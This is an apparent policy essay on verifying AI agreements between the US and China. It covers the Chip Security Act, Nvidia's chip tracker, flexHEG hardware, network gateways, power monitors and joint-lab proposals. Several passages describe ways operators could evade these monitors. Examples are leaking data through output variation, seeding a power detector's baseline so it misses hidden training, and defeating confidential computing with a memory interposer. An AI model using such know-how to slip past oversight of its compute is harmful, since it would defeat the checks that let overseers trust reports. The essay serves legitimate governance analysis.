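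The Act mostly requires reports on chips rather than blocking their use, which is probably the less harmful kind of check, judging by the models of rivalry. But the reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that decides who may buy chips. A buyer whose chip failed a check could lose its future supply even though the chip kept working.

The House text also provides weak verification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can put the chips back in time, which is why nuclear inspectors inspect at short notice. The definition doesn't forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them.

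### From committee to the defence bill

The bill waited ten months for a committee vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, the week after US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. This was a small example of a policy window, in which a scandal made the bill urgent when its text was ready and members of both parties could vote for it.

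Reports of that vote conflict. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published the same day, describes a voice vote, which produces no tally. The official action line, copied in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, gives a vote of 42 to 0, as does Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. The recorded count is more reliable. Committees sometimes hold a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the day, which may explain the difference.

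A second scandal helped the bill in November, when Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under scrutiny over how the company's chips had reached China. By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. In early December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three in the final package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland cited people familiar with the talks who said the bills had changed little.

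The Act was not yet law at that point. Leaders had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Enactment was likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the wording follows the June amendment, Commerce will have up to a year to write the main rule.

### Supporters, chipmakers and Nvidia's change of course

The sponsors describe the Act as a competitive measure. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says it "is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, talks about denying computing power to adversaries. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill because it would make it harder for China to get advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who often opposes these members, wants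 every exported chip to carry a tag.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, makes much the same argument. It says that an estimated 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, and that a government that can't track chips must either block sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. With tracking, it could sell more chips to friendly countries. This would benefit a buyer in Malaysia, for example, and both versions of the bill ask Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the checks. The fund does not present the tool as a step towards an agreement with China.

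The fund also overstates its answer to the fear of hidden controls. It says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the clause it relies on says only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and the June amendment leaves Commerce's other export powers untouched. The fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless something went wrong, although both versions let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of them. The delay check itself is not a backdoor, because it only measures a time and checks a signature, and it can't read the chip's data or switch the chip off. But a foreign government deciding whether to trust the scheme would consider what the law permits as well as what the engineers intend.

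Chipmakers opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. Some critics said major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. According to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key, so new software might be enough. Nvidia's larger worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. If they turned to Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, American officials would be tracking a shrinking share of the world's chips. The waiver in the June amendment addresses this possibility.

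Nvidia then built a tracker anyway. TRT World described it as an optional update, installed by customers, that estimates a chip's location from delays to and from Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang faced senators, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and will let US auditors confirm which chips a company has and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and to apply the new federal rule on remote access to chips.

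The company has not given a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, described any penalties. The announcement covers fewer processors than smugglers are thought to have moved to China in 2024 alone, and the customers who agree to install a tracker are probably not the ones who most need watching. Still, it refuted the claim that the technology was infeasible.

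### Beijing's complaint

China objected to location checks before anyone had put a mandatory one on a chip. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In its notice, the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown technically mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

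The notice is the best evidence that the Act somewhat reduced Beijing's trust in the tool. It came less than three months after Cotton's bill, which directed Commerce to study ways of modifying chips, remotely or otherwise, so the regulator was not inventing the connection. The notice named experts as well as politicians. People who publish a design for a chip control should expect a rival's security agency to read it as a description of something that already exists.

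But the regulator had other reasons to complain. China was promoting its own chips, and doubts about Nvidia's safety encouraged companies to buy them. The complaint was also useful to Beijing in pressing Washington to lift export controls. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it under such scrutiny. Such a refusal would fit a policy of supporting Huawei as well as it would fit distrust of tracking. In November 2026 China was still denouncing the three American chip bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons, an objection to export controls in general.

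None of these statements concerns a scheme that would also apply to American chips. Beijing has objected to chips that report to an American company for the benefit of an American agency, as most governments would in its position. Chinese officials might accept the same timing method if they ran half the servers. But they may have learned to associate all such methods with smuggling raids, and no public evidence settles whether they would accept it.

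### Would a later agreement be easier or harder?

The best argument for the Act as a step towards cooperation is that it would try out the tool in real use. A few years of American enforcement would show negotiators how many servers the location test needs and what a data centre has to reveal. It would also produce the first good figures on how often chips fail the test when they are where they should be, and such false alarms can undermine a deal. Smugglers would test the system harder than any pilot project could. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a partial precedent, because American and Soviet officials became more willing to accept a disputed method after trying it at each other's test sites.

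In 1988, though, both sides took part and each could examine the other's equipment. Under the Act, only one side would learn from the data, and some of what it learned would be about the other's weaknesses. Years of enforcement would also teach smugglers how to beat the check, and a state that wanted to cheat on an agreement could hire them. Officials would know a lot about Nvidia chips in Malaysia but little about Huawei chips in China or Nvidia chips in Virginia, and an agreement between the two governments would depend mostly on the chips in China and Virginia.

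The damage may not be permanent, since Moscow eventually accepted a more equal version of the Open Skies flights it had once dismissed as espionage. A location check could be changed in similar ways, for instance by letting both sides read the code and inspect the servers. But no redesign could have undone the discovery of antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment. No one has shown that Nvidia's tracker contains anything similar. If investigators found that an American agency had used it to plan a cyberattack on a Chinese company, mutual checks would become much less likely.

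Some of the remaining harm was avoidable. The Act could have banned remote shutdown outright with little loss, since its supporters say they don't want that capability, and a ban would have addressed the best-founded part of Beijing's complaint. The United States could also have reduced the harm by running a small trial of the same software on some government-owned chips and publishing the results. A location accurate only to 50 miles would have revealed little that matters to national security, and American officials could then have said that they accept the check themselves. So far, neither the Act nor Nvidia's new requirement applies to chips inside the United States.

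## Verification that binds both sides equally

Verification is symmetric when its checks apply to all parties equally and give none of them information or control that the others lack. Nvidia's tracker falls well short of this, because the company controls it and only customers outside the United States have to install it. Five questions bring out differences of this kind in any device:

- Who builds it?
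- Who can inspect it?
- Who receives its data?
- Who can switch it off, or use it to switch off a chip?
- Does it cover the chips that both sides make?

Unequal coverage can hurt either side. If a US-China agreement covered only Nvidia's chips, Huawei's would go unchecked, and Washington would object.

### A processor that watches the chip

Engineers have proposed devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, largely to address such questions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts: a small processor that monitors an AI chip, and a case that protects it from tampering.

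The small processor checks the chip's work against an agreed rule, such as a limit on the number of calculations in a training run, and signs a certificate if the work complied. The chip's owner can show the certificate to the other side without revealing the model or the data. This processor would be much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design for outsiders to examine.

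A tamper-evident case shows that somebody has opened it, which is enough if inspectors can visit and the owner fears getting caught. A tamper-responsive case permanently disables the chip if somebody attacks it. Petrie and Aarne think promises about future use need the responsive kind, because an owner could otherwise break in and ignore the rule. But a state that copied only the tamper-evident version would get reports from its rival's chips but could not turn them off. A proposal that needs only reports should therefore ask only for tamper-evident cases.

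A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses who would build the device. Rivals could examine an existing design together, or write a new one and make each engineer justify every choice. They have reason to be careful, because people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

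If the two sides can't work together at all, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each side would also build a case, with one case inside the other. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this doubling raises the added cost from about 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But either side could sabotage the chips by making its own processor give a different result. Alternatively, each side could build the case for the other's chips, since each wants a case that the other can't open. This wouldn't work for the processor, because its builder could hide in it a way to restrict the rival's chips.

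Both sides would also watch the factory and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. With 100 sabotaged devices, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Sampling at this rate may be enough to stop a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a thief may need only one compromised device to steal a model.

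The two sides could change the rules in the device after installing it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a new rule takes effect only if every approver, each a major state or bloc, signs it. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer one. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier paper on Yoshua Bengio's website, also suggested that several parties sign renewals of a chip's compliance software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype in which several signatories approve training, and that designers still have to decide what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

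Rules that expire are awkward when there are only two approvers. If both have to sign a renewal, either can shut down every chip by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current rules, but with two approvers, this would let one side act alone. It could then sign a stricter rule in public and secretly extend the old rule for its own data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include kill switches for chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder version in which a chip needs a licence from any one of several major states, so it can be disabled only if all of them refuse. But the same hardware also works with a single state's key. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a device doesn't have to be internationally trustworthy to enforce one country's export controls, so a state could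 drop the other side's key and fit the device to every chip it exports.

Tests so far have covered only parts of the design. In April 2025 the existing prototype took detailed measurements of a chip's power use. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, by the German security laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacks on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Aarne and Petrie name as a possible component. The laboratory tried to read secrets from the chip's physical side effects and to make the chip fail by disturbing it. Other laboratories can repeat the work because the design is open. Protecting the case against tampering is harder. Petrie and Aarne knew of four security devices on sale with the highest US rating for tamper response, but engineers would have to adapt such protection to the size and heat of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne also had no public evidence of how well it would withstand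 an attack by a state.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that new chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of this in less than two years.

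### Inspectors and repeated calculations

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys ways to locate AI chips, to show that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and to confirm that safety tests were run on the right model. Most of the methods need years of research, but governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing inspectors more access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras with existing technology.

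Inspections do well on several of the five questions. Each state can send its own inspectors, who can examine any make of chip, and inspections have no off switch. Their drawback is how much the inspectors see. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point to a detector that identified missiles banned by the 1987 treaty by the neutrons they emitted, and argue that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour that experts would accept.

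A limit on the speed of connections between chips comes closer to such a test for training. Suppose each group of 128 chips has fast internal connections and very slow ones to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, which sends only a little text in and out, but training a large model across many groups would be impractical because it requires constantly exchanging huge updates. Inspectors would have to examine and keep monitoring the networking equipment, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

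*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists this limit alongside limits on the speed and precision of calculations. The main technical worry is that developers are getting better at training over slow connections. A state that adopted the limit only for its own data centres would restrain only itself, while applying it only to the chips it exports would deny its rival computing power.

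Inspectors can also check how a data centre used its chips. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden training run would take 2 million. The operator declares what every chip did, and the inspectors rerun a random selection of the jobs to see whether the results match. If they can account for 6.5 million chip-hours, the remaining 700,000 aren't enough for the forbidden run in that month, although the operator could spread it over three months. To rerun the jobs without learning the operator's secrets, the inspectors need a data centre that both sides trust, which the survey calls a tall order.

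### Monitors outside the chip

Equipment outside the chip can cover hardware from any maker. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that matches the data but can't practically be turned back into it. The other side receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work explains it. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

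The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites the spare fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a code. Some fields need random values, and neither side would trust the other to choose them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

Who builds the gateway matters less here because neither side has to trust the other's processor. Each side supplies the parts it relies on, and passive splitters in the optical fibre give the other side a copy of the light to check. This avoids a difficult problem in the flexHEG design, which is showing that a chip has no hidden circuits. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance of this against a sufficiently capable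 adversary.

The gateway is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to be able to build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times less than a typical 100-gigabit data-centre link, but they point to existing equipment that works at full speed. A more serious problem is that a model's answers vary slightly even under identical conditions, and an operator could hide data in the variation. In their worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Engineers could close most of this gap by making the models' output exactly repeatable. The gateway also can't stop a forbidden calculation inside the building, and an operator with another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio, could bypass it.

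A power monitor observes the calculation itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports on two earlier studies from the same year that trained software to recognise AI training from a chip's electrical behaviour and other readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's version was 97 per cent accurate on kinds of model not in its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Both did much worse against a disguised form of light training that was also missing from their examples. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test raised it to at least 98.

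Kimpson took the reverse approach, recording the permitted work and treating anything different as suspicious. He clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He built the detector using only recordings of idle time and of a model answering requests, then tested it on model training he had disguised in five ways. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training. Run continuously over a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

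The recording of permitted work is the weak point, because the operator could cheat while inspectors are making it. Leaving out a kind of permitted work usually caused constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but secretly adding training did not. The detector's alarm threshold came from 340 stretches of permitted work, and adding 18 stretches, or 90 seconds, of training made it miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms and still caught openly run training, so an inspector who tested it with open training would have thought it was working.

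These results come from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. On the five questions, the monitor has no off switch, and it could probably work on Huawei's chips, though nobody has shown this. The data are more of a concern, because the verifier gets a recording with about 200,000 measurements a second, and a processor's power use can reveal more than the kind of work it is doing. Analysing the recording inside the data centre and releasing only the alarms would reveal less, but then both sides would have to trust the computer that does the analysis.

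### Proofs about training and tests

A developer could also prove mathematically how it trained a model. In a proof of training, the developer commits to hashes of the data, the code and a series of snapshots of the model, and later shows that each snapshot follows from the one before. Ideally, the other side could check the proof without a trusted device or access to the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such protocols nascent, and Shavit left provably secure and efficient versions to future work. A proof covers only the training run the developer declared, so inspectors still need another way to rule out a secret one.

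Confidential computing is closer to practical use, particularly for testing models. A protected part of the processor runs only code that both sides have approved and signs a record of what it ran. One side loads its model and the other its safety tests, and both see only the results. Comparing the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model in use then shows whether they are the same.

Chipmakers build the protection and install its keys, but the model's owner usually has the machine. As of 2025, Nvidia didn't claim that its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. The Hacker News reports that researchers have since defeated the equivalent protection on Intel and AMD server processors with a device that sits between the processor and its memory and costs under $200 to build. An ordinary cloud customer can rely on the provider's guards to keep such devices out, but a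 treaty partner can't, because the provider may be the one cheating.

| Design | Who builds it | Who can inspect it | Who receives the data | Who can switch chips off | Chips from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Both, jointly or in duplicate | Both, at the factory and by random tests | Whoever the owner gives a certificate to | Nobody if it only reports; otherwise the key holders | Yes, if both sides fit it |
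| Inspectors and cameras | Either side, as agreed | Both, if the host may check the equipment | The visiting side | Nobody | Yes |
| Network gateway | Each side builds the parts it relies on | Both, by watching the fibre | The other side, as hashes only | Nobody, but a fault could cut the centre's connection | Yes |
| Power monitor | The verifier | Not settled | The verifier, as a full recording | Nobody | Probably; tested on Nvidia |
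| Proof of training | Nobody, in principle | Anyone who can check the mathematics | The verifier, as a proof | Nobody | Yes, in principle |
| Confidential testing | The chipmaker | Mostly the chipmaker | Both, as test results | Nobody needs to | Only chips with the feature |

### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods work on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It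 attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheater could do forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then use the results for training in a large monitored one. Equal rules for declared chips therefore favour whichever state is better at hiding undeclared ones. This is usually the state with less press freedom and fewer people willing to come forward. Interviews and whistleblower protection only partly offset that advantage.

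### When cheating first stops paying

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that verification can make an agreement stable. Two powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, both race. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing. There is a probability *d* that the race ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth nothing to either side, and *p* is the probability that the side that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

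W(1 − d)p < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state should keep the agreement unless *p*, its chance of winning after cheating, is above 74 per cent. Verification lowers *p*. If the other side finds out quickly and starts racing too, the cheater gains only a short head start, and *p* stays close to one half. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675, which is less than the 1 the state gets from keeping the agreement.

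This result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and a small head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The model also treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the threshold would be 61 per cent.

States also start from unequal positions. With the original numbers, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and refuse to sign. It would sign only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered it something extra.

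Detection has to be quick compared with the time it takes to gain a decisive lead. Kimpson's three-second detection time is far shorter than necessary, but it applies only to chips with a probe attached. A secret data centre could go undetected for months. Slow politics could cause a similar delay, since *p* depends on when the other government acts, and that government may spend a long time arguing about whether an alarm was real.

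In the model, agreements that report violations also do better than agreements that prevent them. If devices block forbidden work on both sides' chips and one side secretly unlocks its own, the other side's chips stay locked while it looks for a way out, and *p* rises. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on reports would probably be more stable. But if one collapsed, both sides would have all their computing power free for a sudden race.

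One-sided checks also upset the balance. If A can see what B is doing but B can't see what A is doing, B's chance of winning by cheating stays near one half, while A could build a long lead in secret. If that lead raised A's chance of winning to 80 per cent, A would gain by cheating even if B complied perfectly. B can predict this, so it has good reason to reject such checks however honest A's officials are.

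### Rewriting a location clause

The following one-sided clause is invented but resembles the Chip Security Act. State A designs most of the world's AI chips and sells some to buyers in state B.

> Every advanced AI chip sold to a buyer in B must report its location to A's trade ministry. The ministry may stop sales to any buyer whose chips fail to report.

A version that binds both states might read:

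> States A and B will check the location of all AI chips above an agreed level of performance on their territory, whoever designed them. Each state will fit a location-reporting device to the chips on its own territory, and neither will sell chips with the device already inside. The two states will publish the device's design and software, and each may take devices at random from the other and test them to destruction. Each state will run half of the servers that time the device's replies. Both will receive every result, which will show only whether a chip is in its declared region. The device will report only while it holds an approval that both states have signed in the past 90 days. They will sign the first approval when inspectors from both have confirmed that each state has fitted the device to 90 per cent of its declared chips. When an approval expires, the device will stop reporting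 and the chip will keep working. The device will have no means of slowing or stopping the chip.

The table shows what happens to each version without the other side's cooperation.

| | One-sided clause | Reciprocal clause |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts it alone | A gets a map of B's chips and grounds for cutting off supply; B learns nothing | A fits devices to its own chips at its own expense, and no reports start |
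| B adopts the same text alone, with the names reversed | B tracks the few chips it sells to A | B fits devices to its own chips, and no reports start |
| One state leaves later | A doesn't need B's consent, so the reports continue | Reports stop within 90 days, and both states keep what they have learned |

The expiry rule is adapted from flexHEG updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a chip locks when its rules expire, so that its owner has to accept new ones. Here only the reporting stops, which removes the incentive to threaten to withhold a signature. Either state can still end the scheme by refusing to sign, but the other would notice before the current approval ran out and could prepare.

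The rule against selling chips with the device inside responds to Beijing's fear of hidden functions in American chips. B's own engineers would install the devices, after taking some apart. An add-on device is easier to remove than one built into the chip, so the inspectors would also need seals, cameras and repeat visits. The clause would take effect later than the one-sided version and cost more, and A would lose the power to punish smugglers through this scheme. A government that mainly wants to stop smuggling would therefore have little reason to prefer it.

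### Three objections to the redraft

The same rules can burden unequal parties differently. Suppose A has five times as many advanced chips as B. A would have more work to do under the reciprocal clause, but the clause may harm B more, because a count of B's chips would show how far behind it is. B's chips may also lack the secure keys that A's newer ones have, in which case B's engineers would have more to build.

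The drafters can deal with some of this by letting A fit its devices first or by having the states share the cost, but they can't settle the larger disagreement about A's lead. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer promising not to threaten others' sovereignty, and a lagging state to want guarantees that preserve the balance of power. A location clause offers neither, so it would probably work best as part of a wider bargain.

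A drafter cannot stop a legislature from deleting clauses 2 to 6. Putting the two-signature requirement in the device's software helps a little, since the published version wouldn't report with only one signature. But programmers could remove that requirement from an open design fairly quickly, and a chipmaker that controls its chips' built-in software could issue a one-sided version without changing the hardware.

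Publishing a design for location checks adds little harm, because Nvidia already has a one-sided tracker. Publishing a design for a case that destroys a chip on command would add more, because nobody has such a case ready for AI chips and a legislature could use it to impose much harsher export controls.

Finally, joint devices may leak secrets. The most capable flexHEG designs read the memory that holds a model while it runs, so one hidden flaw could expose the whole model to a rival. Inspectors would learn about the buildings they visit, and engineers on a joint project would learn how the other side protects its hardware. Aarne and Petrie reply that the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know how the system works anyway, so publishing the details mostly helps independent experts find flaws. This is a good argument for an open design, but it doesn't make the device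 safe. The reciprocal clause avoids the worst of the problem because a location device doesn't need to read the chip's memory, and its designers can leave out any connection to that memory.

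## Offers of access and shared benefits under competition

Governments seldom accept limits without getting something in return, so drafters often include an offer. It may be knowledge about making AI safe, access to models or computing power, or a share of the services and income that AI produces. These offers differ mainly in whether the giver can take them back. Nobody can retrieve a safety method that a rival's engineers have learned, but a data centre operator can cut off a tenant within minutes and a government can stop sending money. The giver takes a risk when it can't withdraw an offer, but if it can do so at will, the recipient is left dependent on it.

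### Safety knowledge

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways such work could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps one's own side. It could expose unrelated secrets, such as the weak points of a country's networks. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They look for these risks in four areas of research.

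| Area | More powerful AI | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, since most only check claims | Small if checks cover what both sides already know | Engineers and inspectors may learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat appear to comply |
| Protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | Unlikely, since they record existing practice | Minimal | Little, outside national security topics | None directly, though states may bend standards to suit their companies |
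| Infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster | Possible, because it has many uses | Limited, because partners can watch the shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of the computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations of models | Unlikely, except indirectly | Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability could improve the rival's models | High for tests of cyberattack skills, low for tests of bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

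They judged verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas, but did not advise anyone to avoid the other two. They based this ranking on reasoning and examples, not measurements, and did not try to compare how much good each area would do.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification well because they ask what a rival could gain while the two sides work together. But one government can also capture the finished tool, such as a system for checking the location of chips. Protocols carry little risk of either kind. For example, a state that adopts an incident-reporting rule alone learns about its own accidents and takes nothing from anyone.

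A RAND commentary gave similar advice in January 2025. It pointed out that a test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train a model to carry them out. Training a model on human ratings, a standard safety method, can teach it the Chinese Communist Party's ideology as easily as American values. RAND therefore thought that risk-management rules, "red lines" for dangerous abilities and lessons from running a safety institute were safer areas for cooperation. It also thought Washington could learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. RAND conceded that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the technical methods themselves, but thought a lead of even a few months might matter if progress sped up.

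The United States and China would have enough to discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every main category of risk except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an order by President Biden that his successor has since cancelled.

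Hawks doubt that the topic of cooperation makes much difference. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic write that China chose an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, for its nuclear programme in 2006. They say that organisations with ties to the Chinese government stole technical data from Westinghouse over the next decade, and that China had a state-owned competitor by 2020. They expect Beijing to trade a show of cooperation on AI safety for looser technology controls, then break the agreements and ask for more.

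Westinghouse did lose technology to theft, but it had also agreed to transfer much of its technology as a condition of the sale. The case is therefore a better warning about selling a complete product to a rival than about comparing incident reports. The prediction about looser controls is harder to dismiss, since Chinese diplomats did raise export controls at the 2024 talks on AI. A proposal can guard against this by keeping safety exchanges and chip licences in separate agreements, so that neither side can trade one for the other.

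### A laboratory with two owners

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries share the models themselves. They think neither country will give up advanced AI, because the models with military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by handing one over. The obstacle is trust, since the leader could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

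The proposal would merge two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that both governments fund well enough to keep it the best in the world. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two states would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise, one state could run thousands of times more copies of the same model than the other.

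If it worked, neither state would have to fear that the other would get there first. But the laboratory has to stay ahead of anything its owners do in private. Suppose A has *r* times as much computing power as B, each gives the laboratory a share *s* of what it has, and the largest computer produces the best model. Counting B's total as 1, the laboratory gets s(r + 1) and A keeps r(1 − s). The laboratory is ahead only if

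s > r / (2r + 1)

For a joint laboratory to have more computing power than either state keeps for itself, two states with equal computing power would each have to contribute more than a third of it. If state A has five times as much as state B, each has to contribute more than 45 per cent. Even that may not be enough, because A's researchers could take the laboratory's discoveries home and build on them with A's private computers. Each government would also need to know that the other had declared all its chips, which no existing method can guarantee.

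The plan does badly if one side adopts it alone. Without the Chinese partner, it becomes an argument for a crash programme that merges a country's best AI companies and funds them with public money. A collapse halfway through would be just as hard to repair, since both states would keep the latest model and everything their staff had learned. The equal split of inference compute is B's strongest protection, but it is also the part A's legislature would be most likely to delete, because it would give a rival large numbers of the chips that A's export rules withhold.

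### The American rule on rented computing power

Renting out computing power seems safer than selling chips or sharing models, because the owner keeps the hardware. Until recently, it also let Chinese companies use chips they couldn't buy. As Washington tightened its controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented time on the chips to customers in China. American officials had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

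The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

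The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds linked sites together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by dividing its work among them. Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train leading models, so a limit this low also catches a good deal of ordinary commercial work. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and promised to consider other applications case by case.

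The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A Malaysian data centre that starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company next year will need American permission, even if it uses hardware it already owns. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

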